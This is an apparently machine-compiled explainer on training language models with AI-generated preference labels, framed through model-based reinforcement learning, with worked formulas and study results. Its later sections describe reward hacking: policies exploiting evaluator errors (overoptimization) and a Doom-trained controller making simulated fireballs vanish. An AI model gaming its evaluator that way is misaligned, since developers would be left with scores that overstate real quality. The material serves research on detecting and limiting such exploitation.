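# What model-based reinforcement learning teaches about trusting synthetic preference data

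## Background: learned evaluators and learned models of the world

In preference training, developers adjust a language model toward responses that people judge better and away from those they judge worse. Human judgements take time and money to collect, so developers now get many of them from a learned evaluator, a model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent, such as the controller of a robot, similarly practises partly inside a learned model of its surroundings, so it needs fewer trials in the real world. Both the evaluator and the model of the surroundings are wrong in places, and a system trained on either can pick up those mistakes.

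### From comparisons to a reward model

In the pipeline that *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats as standard, developers first fine-tune a pre-trained language model on examples of good responses. The result is the initial policy. A policy assigns probabilities to possible responses to a prompt, and "the policy" will always mean the model being trained. The developers then sample two responses to each of many prompts and ask annotators which is better. They ask for comparisons because, as the researcher Nathan Lambert points out in the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves.

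A label on one pair records only which response won. It does not record by how much, or whether either response was any good. To get from such verdicts to scores, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score and that only the gap between two scores decides how often people choose one response over the other. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

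P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, and the probability is 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. The formula predicts that about 73 annotators in 100 would pick A. A lead of 3 points would raise the probability to 0.95. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction as 2 and 1, so a score has no meaning by itself. Comparing scores across prompts is also unsafe, because adding a constant to the score of every response to one prompt changes none of the predictions.

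A reward model is a neural network that produces these scores. Developers often build it from the fine-tuned language model by adding a final layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. They fit it by maximum likelihood, so the loss on each labelled pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the observed label. In the example above, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B, and the less expected label changes the scores more. After training on many thousands of pairs, the network can score responses that no annotator has seen.

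The formula assumes that people's preferences are more consistent than they are. Lambert notes that preferences shift with time and framing and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. A reward model also has to reduce helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste to one number, so some of its error would remain even with unlimited labels.

### Training the policy on scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm raises the probability of responses that score well. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of text that annotators compared. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the fine-tuned model that training started from, and maximize

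average score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures the move. If the policy gives response y the probability p(y) and the reference gives it q(y), then

KL(policy ‖ reference) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)]

with the sum running over all possible responses. The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. Take a prompt with only two possible responses, to which the reference gives 0.5 each, and a policy that has moved to 0.88 and 0.12. The divergence is 0.88 × ln(0.88/0.5) + 0.12 × ln(0.12/0.5), which comes to 0.33 nats. Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero. The order matters, too: averaging under the reference's probabilities instead would give 0.43.

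The best policy for this objective multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. If two responses score 2 and 1 and the reference gives them equal probability, then with β = 1 the policy gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 0.73, at a divergence of 0.11 nats. Halving β raises this probability to 0.88, as in the example. At β = 0.1, the policy puts nearly all the probability on the higher-scoring response, and the divergence approaches its maximum for this case, ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Real policies choose among far more responses and can diverge much further from the reference. A policy that always gave an answer the reference produces once in a thousand tries would have a divergence of 6.9 nats.

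Choosing a small β means placing a lot of trust in a one-point difference between two learned scores. The policy follows that difference just as readily if it is an error. With enough training, the evaluator's score can keep rising while people's opinion of the responses falls. Researchers call this stage overoptimization.

### Training on labelled pairs directly

Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can drop the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), turns the formula for the best policy around. If a policy is optimal for some scores, then one can read the scores off the policy: each equals β times the logarithm of p(y)/q(y), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley and Terry's formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy's own probabilities:

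loss = −ln σ( β ln [p(winner)/q(winner)] − β ln [p(loser)/q(loser)] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Training raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, and pushes hardest on pairs that the policy still has in the wrong order. Suppose that β is 0.1 and the policy has doubled the winner's probability and halved the loser's. The implied score gap is then only 0.14, and the implied chance that people prefer the winner is 53%. On a pair whose label is certain, there is plenty of pushing left to do.

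RLHF and plain DPO differ in when they use the evaluator. In RLHF, the reward model scores the policy's responses throughout training, including kinds of response that did not exist when annotators labelled the data. Plain DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs and does not need new text to be scored. If a model labelled those pairs, the policy can still learn that model's mistakes, but they are all in the dataset before training starts.

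### Gold labels, silver labels and what they cost

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calls its human preference labels "gold" and those produced by language models "silver". The human annotators followed a strict protocol, and the language models were shown similar human-labelled examples. Even the human annotators could use search engines and AI assistants, as long as the final verdict was their own. The project gathered 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million, and only its first stage, of about one million pairs, involved people.

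A silver label is a preference label that a learned evaluator produced and no person has checked. A gold label comes from the source one wants to satisfy. That source is usually people, but many experiments use a large reward model instead because it can label millions of responses very cheaply. Those experiments measure agreement with the large model, and people may not agree to the same extent.

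Silver labels can come from a reward model, an AI judge or the policy itself. A reward model trained on human comparisons can label a new pair by scoring both responses. An AI judge reads the responses and writes its verdict as text. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) classes such judges as generative reward models. The earliest documented large-scale example is Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), in which a language model picked the better of two responses according to a principle from a written list. At that time, Anthropic used the model only for harmlessness labels and left helpfulness to people. The policy can also judge its own responses, but a known hazard is that language models tend to favour their own writing over that of other models.

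The main attraction of synthetic preference labels is their low price. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts a human preference label in 2026 at $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and a label from a leading AI model at under one cent. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates $1.30 to $1.55 per human-labelled pair, based on the costs of a 2022 crowdwork project. Its synthetic pairs cost about 1.0 cent for helpfulness and 1.9 cents for summarization, including the text of the conversations. Nearly all of that paid for judging, because the judge voted 32 times on every pair, at about three hundredths of a cent per vote. Simpler labels are cheaper, whether they come from humans or AI. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports 8.3 cents per human label and a tenth of a cent per label from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for deciding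 whether TikTok comments contain hate speech.

At these prices, $1,000 buys 769 human-labelled helpfulness pairs or roughly 98,000 synthetic ones. Banerjee and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the data each budget could buy. Models trained on synthetic data made most of their gains within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off. Human data overtook synthetic data on helpfulness only at $13,000, and for only two of the three models. It never caught up on summarization. An AI judge picked the winners, which may favour models trained on another AI judge's labels.

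The researchers compared the judge that decided these wins with two human annotators, both from their own team, on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time, and the judge agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time. On summarization, the annotators agreed with each other only 60% of the time, and the judge agreed with each of them more often than that. Fifty comparisons are too few to distinguish figures this close, but they do show how inconsistent the human standard is.

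The two kinds of label also differ in their errors. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise but not bias, so a judge that overrates long answers will still overrate them in the hundred-thousandth pair. Repeated voting doesn't remove bias either. The judge that labelled the synthetic helpfulness pairs matched its own majority verdict in 92% of votes, which shows only that it was consistent.

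Human preference data is slow to collect as well as expensive. According to Lambert, a small contract costs about $500,000 and delivers data in weekly batches over about six weeks, and buyers must book annotators for mathematics or coding weeks ahead. The best comparisons are between responses from the current policy or a similar one, but the policy may have changed by the time a batch arrives.

Laboratories have moved a long way toward silver labels, though the extent is partly secret. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer, describes one of the more radical approaches. For tasks without a checkable answer, the policy itself replaces the conventional reward model and judges responses against a rubric (a list of criteria). Reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its writing. The developers report needing "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".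 According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 suggest that their developers also build rubric-like criteria into training or data preparation, often with little documentation. NVIDIA combines purchased human preferences with AI feedback. Lambert writes that companies across the industry still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and no outsider knows how the leading laboratories balance human and AI labels.

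### Reinforcement learning with a learned model

Reinforcement learning in its general form concerns an agent that acts in steps. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a next state. Its policy assigns probabilities to actions in each state, much as a language model assigns them to responses given a prompt. The agent learns to maximize the discounted sum of its rewards,

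r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now is worth 0.35 today; with γ = 0.99 it is worth 0.90. As a rough guide, the agent looks 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, so 10 steps in one case and 100 in the other.

A model-free method learns only from steps the agent has actually taken. A model-based method also uses a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Sometimes this model comes from rules that are known exactly, as in chess. Otherwise the agent learns it from its record of real transitions, which requires no reward labels. The agent can use the model to plan, by trying out sequences of actions in it before acting, or to generate extra training data, known as imagined experience.

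An agent with a good model may need far fewer real steps, but good average prediction does not guarantee good decisions. Shurui Liu explains in the course notes *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a small error can be disastrous if it creates a false path to high reward that the agent then keeps choosing. Errors also compound when the model predicts from its own predictions, so many methods simulate only a few steps at a time. Lambert sees the same mismatch in RLHF, where developers train the reward model to classify preferences correctly but want it to produce a good policy.

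The classic way of mixing real and imagined experience is Dyna, which Sutton (1990) introduced in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming*. The agent takes a real action and observes the reward and the next state. It learns from that transition in the ordinary way and also uses it to update the dynamics model. It then picks some states and an action in each, uses the model to predict the outcomes, and learns from these imagined transitions by the same rule before acting in the world again.

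Sutton's companion paper, *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, tested the loop in a maze on a 6-by-9 grid, with a reward only at the goal. The agent took 0, 10 or 100 imagined steps for every real one. With 100 imagined steps, it had generally found the shortest route by its fourth trip. With none, it learned far more slowly, because it learned only one more step of the route on each early trip, starting from the goal and working backward.

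Sutton also changed the maze after the agents had learned it. In one experiment, a shortcut opened while the old route stayed usable. He tested three versions of Dyna, each with ten imagined steps per real step, and only one found the shortcut. That version gave the agent a bonus for actions it had not tried in the real maze for a long time, which slightly reduced the reward it collected while the maze stayed the same. The other two kept practising in a model where the shortcut was still a wall, and more imagined steps could not have corrected that error.

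## Silver labels as imagined experience

A Dyna agent learns partly from what happened in the maze and partly from what its model predicts would have happened. A language model that trains on both gold and silver labels learns in a similar way. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a preference-training system called SEA and describes it as a form of Dyna. The terms correspond as follows.

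| Model-based reinforcement learning | Preference training |
|---|---|
| State | Prompt |
| Action | Response |
| Learned model of the surroundings | Learned evaluator |
| Real interaction | Gold label |
| Imagined transition | Silver-labelled pair |
| Longer rollout | Policy further from the responses that carry gold labels |

The last row goes beyond what Liu and colleagues propose, and it fits least well. A long rollout and a policy that has moved far from its starting point both take the learned model outside its training data. But each rollout ends, and the next one starts from a real state with no accumulated error. The policy keeps moving throughout training, and a fresh prompt doesn't undo that. To get the same reset, developers have to collect gold labels on the policy's current responses and update the evaluator with them.

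The analogy is also inexact in smaller ways. A silver-labelled pair is less imaginary than a Dyna transition, because the policy actually generated both responses and only the preference label is predicted. A gold label is also less reliable than a real transition, because annotators often disagree, whereas the square the maze agent reaches is correct by definition.

Liu and colleagues also class ordinary RLHF as offline model-based reinforcement learning, because the policy trains entirely on the predictions of a reward model fitted in advance. They liken DPO and its relatives to model-free learning, because the policy trains directly on the labels. The gold share, which is the fraction of the policy's training comparisons that carry gold labels, puts both on one scale. It is 0 in ordinary RLHF, 1 in DPO on human-labelled pairs, and between the two in SEA.

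### How SEA mixes the two kinds of label

SEA's evaluator is a frozen language model with 0.4 billion parameters and 20 small networks, or heads, on top. Each head scores a response separately. The heads start from different random weights, and a penalty on moving away from those weights keeps them diverse. They tend to agree where the gold labels determine the answer and to disagree elsewhere, so their disagreement is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that more data would remove.

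Training repeats this loop:

1. The policy writes 20 responses to a prompt.
2. SEA picks a head at random and selects the response that this head scores highest.
3. As the opponent, it selects the response for which the heads disagree most about who would win.
4. With a probability equal to the gold share, SEA sends the pair to the gold source and stores the result as training data for the evaluator. Otherwise, a randomly chosen head labels the pair.
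5. The heads train on the stored gold labels. The policy trains on the new pairs, gold and silver alike, with DPO or a similar loss.

Step 3 suits paid annotators, who don't mind reading a poor response if the comparison is informative. For a live product, SEA has a variant that chooses both responses for their high scores. Both versions favor uncertain responses, whereas pessimistic methods lower those responses' scores.

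Silver labels never enter the evaluator's training data. If they did, the heads would train on one another's predictions, and their disagreement could shrink without any new evidence. Dyna likewise updates its dynamics model only on real transitions.

The gold share starts at 1 and falls to 0.7 after the first 1,000 samples, when the heads have learned enough to be somewhat useful labellers. After that, the policy trains on about three silver pairs for every seven gold ones. This is cautious compared with the original Dyna, where Sutton's maze agent with 100 imagined steps per real step drew only 1% of its experience from the real maze.

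Liu and colleagues tested SEA on summaries of Reddit posts, with policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and a budget of 50,000 gold labels. The gold labels came from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model about 20 times the size of SEA's own evaluator, rather than from people. The same model judged the finished policies. To reach a given win rate, SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many gold labels as online DPO, which labels whatever pairs the current policy produces. SEA also did best when GPT-4o-mini replaced the reward model as the source of preferences, although the results were noisier.

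The researchers' comparison of three versions of the 1-billion-parameter system helps show how much of this saving comes from the silver labels. The simplest version, online DPO, performed worst. A version that used the heads to choose informative pairs but trained the policy only on gold labels did better, and full SEA, which adds silver labels, did best. The order was the same when each system wrote several responses at test time and returned the one its evaluator scored highest.

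The silver labels seem to account for the smaller part of SEA's gain. At a gold share of 0.7, seven of every ten training pairs have gold labels. If a silver pair improved the policy as much as a gold one, silver labels would cut the gold labels needed by a factor of 1.43, well short of the factor of two to five that SEA achieved. This estimate may be too low, because silver labels also affect the responses the policy generates next. Training on individual heads' labels makes the policy produce more responses that some head scores highly, which gives SEA better candidates to choose from.

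A later system from Google DeepMind relies on its evaluator far more. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) never train the policy directly on gold labels. Even when the gold source has just labelled a pair, the policy learns from the evaluator's predicted probability. For each gold label, the policy trains on four pairs scored by the evaluator: the labelled pair, a pair made up of the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses to the same prompt, and two similar pairs from a new prompt. As in SEA, the evaluator learns only from gold labels.

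With fewer than 20,000 gold labels, this system matched offline RLHF with 200,000. The tenfold reduction isn't comparable with SEA's, because online DPO is a stronger baseline than offline RLHF, which collects all its labels on the starting policy's responses. The gold labels again came from a reward model, this time one built on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Asghari and colleagues also tried to update the policy without a reward model, and their best attempt was clearly worse. In this simulation, the policy learned more from an evaluator's predictions than from the gold labels used to train that evaluator. A likely reason is that a gold label records one win or loss, while the evaluator's prediction draws on thousands of earlier labels and can fall anywhere between the two.

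So a low gold share is not reckless in itself. Asghari and colleagues have a gold share of zero, but they update the evaluator with 64 new gold labels in every round, before the policy changes again. Ordinary RLHF also has a gold share of zero, but its evaluator stays fixed while the policy changes.

### Why only the reward has to be learned

A robot's dynamics model has to predict where the robot will be after it moves. For a language model writing a single response, *From r to Q* (2024) defines the state as the text so far, the action as the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the next state as the old text with that token added. This rule is already known, so it doesn't have to be learned from data.

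One can also treat the whole response as a single action. The agent sees a prompt, chooses a response, receives one reward and stops, which is called a contextual bandit. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the main appeal of this view is that the agent has no dynamics to explore. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) notes that RLHF sets the discount factor to 1, which means that a reward at the end of the response counts in full for every token. When the whole response is the action, however, no further action follows, so there is nothing to discount and the factor may as well be 0.

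This matters because of a result in Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, which separates the damage done by a wrong dynamics model from the damage done by a wrong reward model. Let J be the discounted sum of rewards that a policy collects in the real environment and Ĵ the sum it collects in the learned one. Their Lemma 1 states that

|J − Ĵ| ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + γ L_r (1 + L_π) ε_dyn / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ L_f (1 + L_π))]

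Here ε_rew is the learned reward's largest error on any state and action, and ε_dyn is the largest distance between a predicted next state and the true one. L_f, L_r and L_π limit how much the next state, the reward and the policy's action, respectively, can change per unit of change in their inputs. The lemma holds only if γ L_f (1 + L_π) is below 1.

To prove this, we run the same policy from the same state in the real and the learned environment. After one step, the two states are at most ε_dyn apart. Each later step multiplies this gap by at most L_f (1 + L_π), because both the state and the chosen action now differ, and adds up to ε_dyn of new error. If the multiplier is 0.9, the gap can reach 1.9 times ε_dyn after two steps and 6.5 times after ten. At every step, the imagined reward is off by at most L_r (1 + L_π) times the gap, because the state is wrong, plus ε_rew, because the reward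 model is wrong. Summing the discounted reward errors gives the formula.

The discount factor has a strong effect on the balance between the two terms. Take L_f = 0.6, L_r = 1 and L_π = 0.5, values chosen only for illustration:

| Discount factor γ | Multiplier on reward error | Multiplier on dynamics error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

At a discount factor of zero, the lemma reduces to |J − Ĵ| ≤ ε_rew. The dynamics term disappears, so errors no longer compound. An evaluator that misjudges one response does not carry a false state into its next judgement, which starts from a real prompt and response. The same holds if each token is treated as a step, because ε_dyn is then zero.

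Timor and colleagues also use the lemma to divide a budget between transitions, which teach the dynamics model, and reward labels. Suppose that the dynamics error falls with the number of samples N_dyn as N_dyn^(−α), and the reward error as N_rew^(−β). If the two kinds of sample cost c_dyn and c_rew each, the bound is smallest when

N_dyn / N_rew = (α/β) × [γ L_r (1 + L_π) / (1 − γ L_f (1 + L_π))] × (c_rew / c_dyn) × (ε_dyn / ε_rew)

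As the discount factor approaches zero, the factor in square brackets and the ratio both approach zero. For single-turn text, the whole budget should be spent on preference labels.

In a small artificial control problem, Timor and colleagues measured exponents of 0.11 for the dynamics and 0.96 for the reward, so ten times as much data removed 89% of the reward error but only 22% of the dynamics error. Human preferences may well be harder to learn than this reward, which was the output of a fixed random network and was learned by a network of the same design from exact values instead of noisy comparisons.

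The formulas predict the direction of an effect better than its size. The bound held in all 525 configurations tested, but the median bound was 29 times the actual gap in one family of problems and 286 times in the other. With the lemma's worst-case constants, the budget formula overstated the best ratio of transitions to reward labels by a factor of about 2,000.

### The remaining error grows as the policy moves

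The remaining term, ε_rew, is a maximum over every possible prompt and response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens, and one nonsense string with an absurdly high score is enough to make ε_rew large. Developers can infer almost nothing about this maximum from accuracy on a test set. Such a string can matter even if it is rare, because training searches for high scores and may well find it.

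A more usable bound starts from the evaluator's average error on the kind of data it learned from. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, consider rewards between 0 and 1 and show that

error in the policy's average reward ≤ C × (root-mean-square error on the labelled distribution)

The coverage factor C measures how far the policy has left that distribution. If the labelled responses came from the reference policy and the prompts are the same, C is the square root of Σ p(y)²/q(y), averaged over prompts, with p(y) and q(y) as in the formula for KL divergence. C is 1 for a policy that has not moved, and 1.26 for the earlier example of a policy that went from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.88 and 0.12. A policy that always gives an answer the reference produces once in a thousand tries has a C of 31.6. An evaluator with a root-mean-square error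 of 0.02 could misjudge that policy's average reward by 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The coverage factor is at least e^(KL/2), so this minimum doubles with every 1.4 nats that the policy moves. Limiting the KL divergence keeps responses close to labelled ones, just as short rollouts in model-based policy optimization (MBPO) keep imagined states close to real ones.

The mix of prompts can also change. Tang and colleagues show that C is at most the product of one factor for the change in prompts and another for the change in the policy. Suppose coding questions make up 10% of the labelled prompts but 50% of the training prompts. The prompt factor is then 1.67, even if the policy hasn't changed.

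Collecting more labels on the starting policy's responses does not completely solve the problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a reward model that cannot represent people's preferences perfectly. The best fit for the starting policy's responses is generally not the best fit for a later policy's, so even unlimited labels on the old responses would leave the model fitted to the wrong distribution.

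All this describes how large the error may become, but it can also stay small. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a small language model trained for 100 steps on a judge's estimate of the probability that each answer was correct. An answer key hidden from the judge showed which of the 25,600 answers were actually correct. On average, the judge's reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the model's true accuracy throughout the run, and the gap showed no sign of growing. This was a fairly mild test of the judge, though, because the run was short, the questions had definite answers, and in 57% of the groups of eight answers that the model learned from, all eight were right or all eight were wrong. Such groups gave the model almost no training signal, and so little opportunity to exploit the judge.

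### What changes for agents that act over many turns

An agent that browses the web or uses software tools doesn't know in advance what state an action will lead to. If a learned simulator generates the page that appears after the agent clicks a button, the agent's next action depends on a prediction, and the dynamics term applies again.

Errors compound only when predicted states become the starting points for further predictions, so using a simulator does not by itself make them compound. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026), a language model replaces the slow execution of a research agent's code. Given the task and the finished solution, it predicts the score that the solution would have earned. The paper calls this a world model, but it functions as an evaluator, because it makes one prediction per solution and the agent takes no further action based on that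 prediction.

That does happen in DreamGym, a system from Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*. A fine-tuned language model plays the environment. It reads the agent's action and the history so far, reasons about the consequences in text, and then produces both the next state and the reward. The researchers bound the resulting error in the agent's return by

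ε_R / (1 − γ) + 2γ R_max ε_P / (1 − γ)²

where ε_R is the largest reward error, R_max the largest possible reward and ε_P the largest error in the probabilities of next states. With R_max = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, reward error counts 10 times and transition error 180 times. At 0.99, the multipliers are 100 and 19,800. This bound, too, is very loose. DreamGym gives a single reward of 1 for a completed task, so a return can never exceed 1, yet at γ = 0.9 a transition error of one percentage point already permits an error of 1.8.

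The experimental results are more encouraging than the bound. The table gives success rates in the actual benchmark environments, averaged over three language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, all trained with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO.

| Environment | 80,000 real steps | Simulated steps only | Simulated steps, then 5,000 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 64.4% | 63.8% | 72.5% |
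| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 72.0% | 66.5% | 74.4% |
| WebArena-Lite (realistic websites) | 6.5% | 11.7% | 11.6% |

Training in simulation alone roughly tied with real training on WebShop and fell 5.5 points short on ALFWorld. Its lead on WebArena-Lite is weaker evidence, because real training there was badly hampered. The researchers could run only four copies of the websites at once, and the benchmark graded some tasks wrongly. The "simulated steps only" system also still needed real data, since the WebShop simulator had learned from 3,600 recorded sessions, typically of about ten steps each.

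The last column is the most interesting for preference training. On WebShop and ALFWorld, adding 5,000 real steps after the simulated ones raised the agents' scores by about 8 points, above those of agents trained with 80,000 real steps. Real experience seems to have helped most after training on imagined experience. It is unclear whether a few gold labels after many silver ones would help as much, because Chen and colleagues had an environment that could check success, while preference training has only people's judgements.

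Longer tasks are harder to simulate. Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R-WoM*, found language models unreliable at modelling computer environments over long horizons, and they feed tutorials to the simulator to keep it closer to the facts. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, warns that simulators can invent plausible but false transitions that the policy learns to exploit. Another survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), describes drift when an agent explores states missing from its simulator's training data. Each simulated session moves further from reality step by step, which adds to the policy's movement away from the recorded behaviour over the course of training.

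Some developers respond by leaving less for the simulator to predict. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes one system that puts a real database behind each synthetic environment, so a tool call runs an actual query and returns stored data. As ordinary software produces more of the next state, the agent's situation gets closer to single-turn text, where only the evaluator can be wrong.

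## How policies exploit the errors of a learned model

The bounds on an evaluator's error describe a worst case, and training tends to move a policy toward it. Training favors responses with high scores, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it.

### Why selection favours overrated responses

Suppose an evaluator scores 16 responses to one prompt and we keep the one with the highest score. Each score is the response's true quality plus an error. Even if the errors average zero over all responses, the winner's error will usually be positive, because a positive error helps a response win. Scoring more responses raises the chance that one of them has a very large error.

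An error that is the same for every response does no harm, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses this fact to distinguish a policy that exploits its judge from a judge that is simply lenient. Every 20 training steps, it grades the policy with both the training judge and a stronger judge. A constant bias in either judge shifts all of that judge's scores equally, so only errors that the policy learns to exploit can make the gap between the two judges' scores grow during training.

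The selection effect is easy to calculate when quality and error are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and standard deviations σ_X and σ_Z. A response with score s then has an expected true quality of

s × σ_X² / (σ_X² + σ_Z²)

If the two standard deviations are equal, half of a high score is luck. Now take best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and returns the one with the highest score. Its expected true quality is

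m_n × σ_X² / √(σ_X² + σ_Z²)

where m_n is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard Gaussian, about 1.77 for n = 16. A perfect evaluator would achieve m_n × σ_X, so with equal standard deviations the errors cost 29% of the gain. But m_n keeps growing with n, so more selection always helps. Even if the errors had ten times the standard deviation of the quality, selection would still deliver a tenth of the perfect evaluator's gain. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the first formula and show that it holds approximately for small bounded errors of other shapes. Independent noise of this kind shrinks the true gain and never reverses it.

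True quality falls only if the errors are larger or distributed differently among the responses most likely to be selected. Suppose one response in 1,000 is junk with a true quality of −3, and the evaluator gives it a score of 8. All other responses follow the Gaussian example, with both standard deviations equal to 1. The divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

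| Responses sampled (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Score without junk | True quality without junk | True quality with junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −1.05 |

With 4 samples, junk turns up in 0.4% of the sets and hardly matters. With 1,000 samples, it turns up in 63% of them, and when it does, it almost always wins. An ordinary accuracy test would barely detect the problem, because the flaw lowers the evaluator's accuracy on random pairs by only 0.15 percentage points, from 75%.

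### Agents that exploit a learned environment

Researchers in model-based reinforcement learning call this behaviour model exploitation. The best-known example comes from Ha and Schmidhuber's *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of *World Models* (2018). The paper uses a game based on Doom in which monsters throw fireballs across a room. The agent earns a point for every time step it survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network on recordings of random play to predict the game, then trained a small controller entirely within the network's simulation.

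The results depended on the temperature, which controls how random the predictions are. At a temperature of 0.10, the controller survived an average of 2,086 steps in the learned game but only 193 in the real one, fewer than the 210 survived by an agent acting at random. In early experiments, the controller had found ways of moving that kept the predicted monsters from firing in some runs and made fireballs vanish as they formed. It also had access to the network's internal state, which made such tricks easier to find.

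At a temperature of 1.15, the controller survived 918 steps in the learned game and 1,092 in the real one, where 750 counts as solving the task. The extra noise made narrow tricks unreliable, so the controller had to learn to dodge. Too much noise also hurt performance, and at 1.30 the real score fell to 753 steps.

Much larger models have the same weakness. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains robot policies inside a video generator that predicts what the robot's camera will show. In one example, the predicted video shows a successful grasp, but the same actions fail in reality. During training, the policy's success rate in the predicted videos could keep rising while its success rate in the actual benchmark environment lagged behind. The gap narrowed after the researchers updated the generator with recordings of the partly trained policy.

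Some of these errors make policies look more successful than they are, even before any policy has trained in the learned model. *DreamTrue* (2026) ran the recorded actions of four robot policies through several video models and compared the predicted outcomes with those of a physics simulator. The baseline models often showed a completed task after a failed grasp. They overestimated poor policies the most. According to the line fitted to their results, a policy that never succeeds would appear to succeed about 9% of the time, while one that succeeds 90% of the time would appear to succeed 91% of the time.

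*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a learned dynamics model can nearly always be exploited. It calls a model exploitable if some policy A earns more reward than another policy B in the real environment but less in the model. If the available policies include at least one policy together with all its slight variations, every learned model is exploitable unless it ranks all the available policies in the same order as in the real environment or gives them all the same value.

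The proof compares the small policy changes that raise the real return with those that raise the learned return. If the two sets differ for even one policy, some small change raises the learned return and lowers the real one. If they match for every policy, the two returns rank policies identically. The same argument covers learned rewards, for which Skalse and colleagues had already proved the result in 2022. The proof does not show how much real return the policy would lose or whether training would find the harmful change, so an evaluator could still work well in practice.

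The paper also shows where the two fields differ. One can recast any exploitable dynamics model as an exploitable reward, but the reverse is not always possible, for example with single-response text, where only the reward has to be learned.

### Measuring overoptimization

Gao and colleagues did the founding study of how policies exploit reward model errors in preference training. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each small reward model, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. With more optimization, the gold model's score rose and then fell, while the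 small model's score kept rising.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas describe the gain in gold score:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β ln d)

The constants α and β come from fitting the curves and differ between the two methods. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, which has the same symbol. Roughly, α describes how quickly the policy improves at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimization sets in later.

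To find the peak for reinforcement learning, we set the derivative, α − β ln d − β, to zero. This gives

d = e^(α/β − 1), or a KL divergence of e^(2α/β − 2)

and the gain at that point is β × d. The gain is back at zero when ln d = α/β, at a divergence of e^(2α/β). Take α = 1 and β = 0.4, values chosen only for illustration. The peak then lies at d = 4.48, or about 20 nats, with a gain of 1.79 standard deviations of the gold score. At about 148 nats the gain is gone, and any further training leaves the policy worse than it was at the start.

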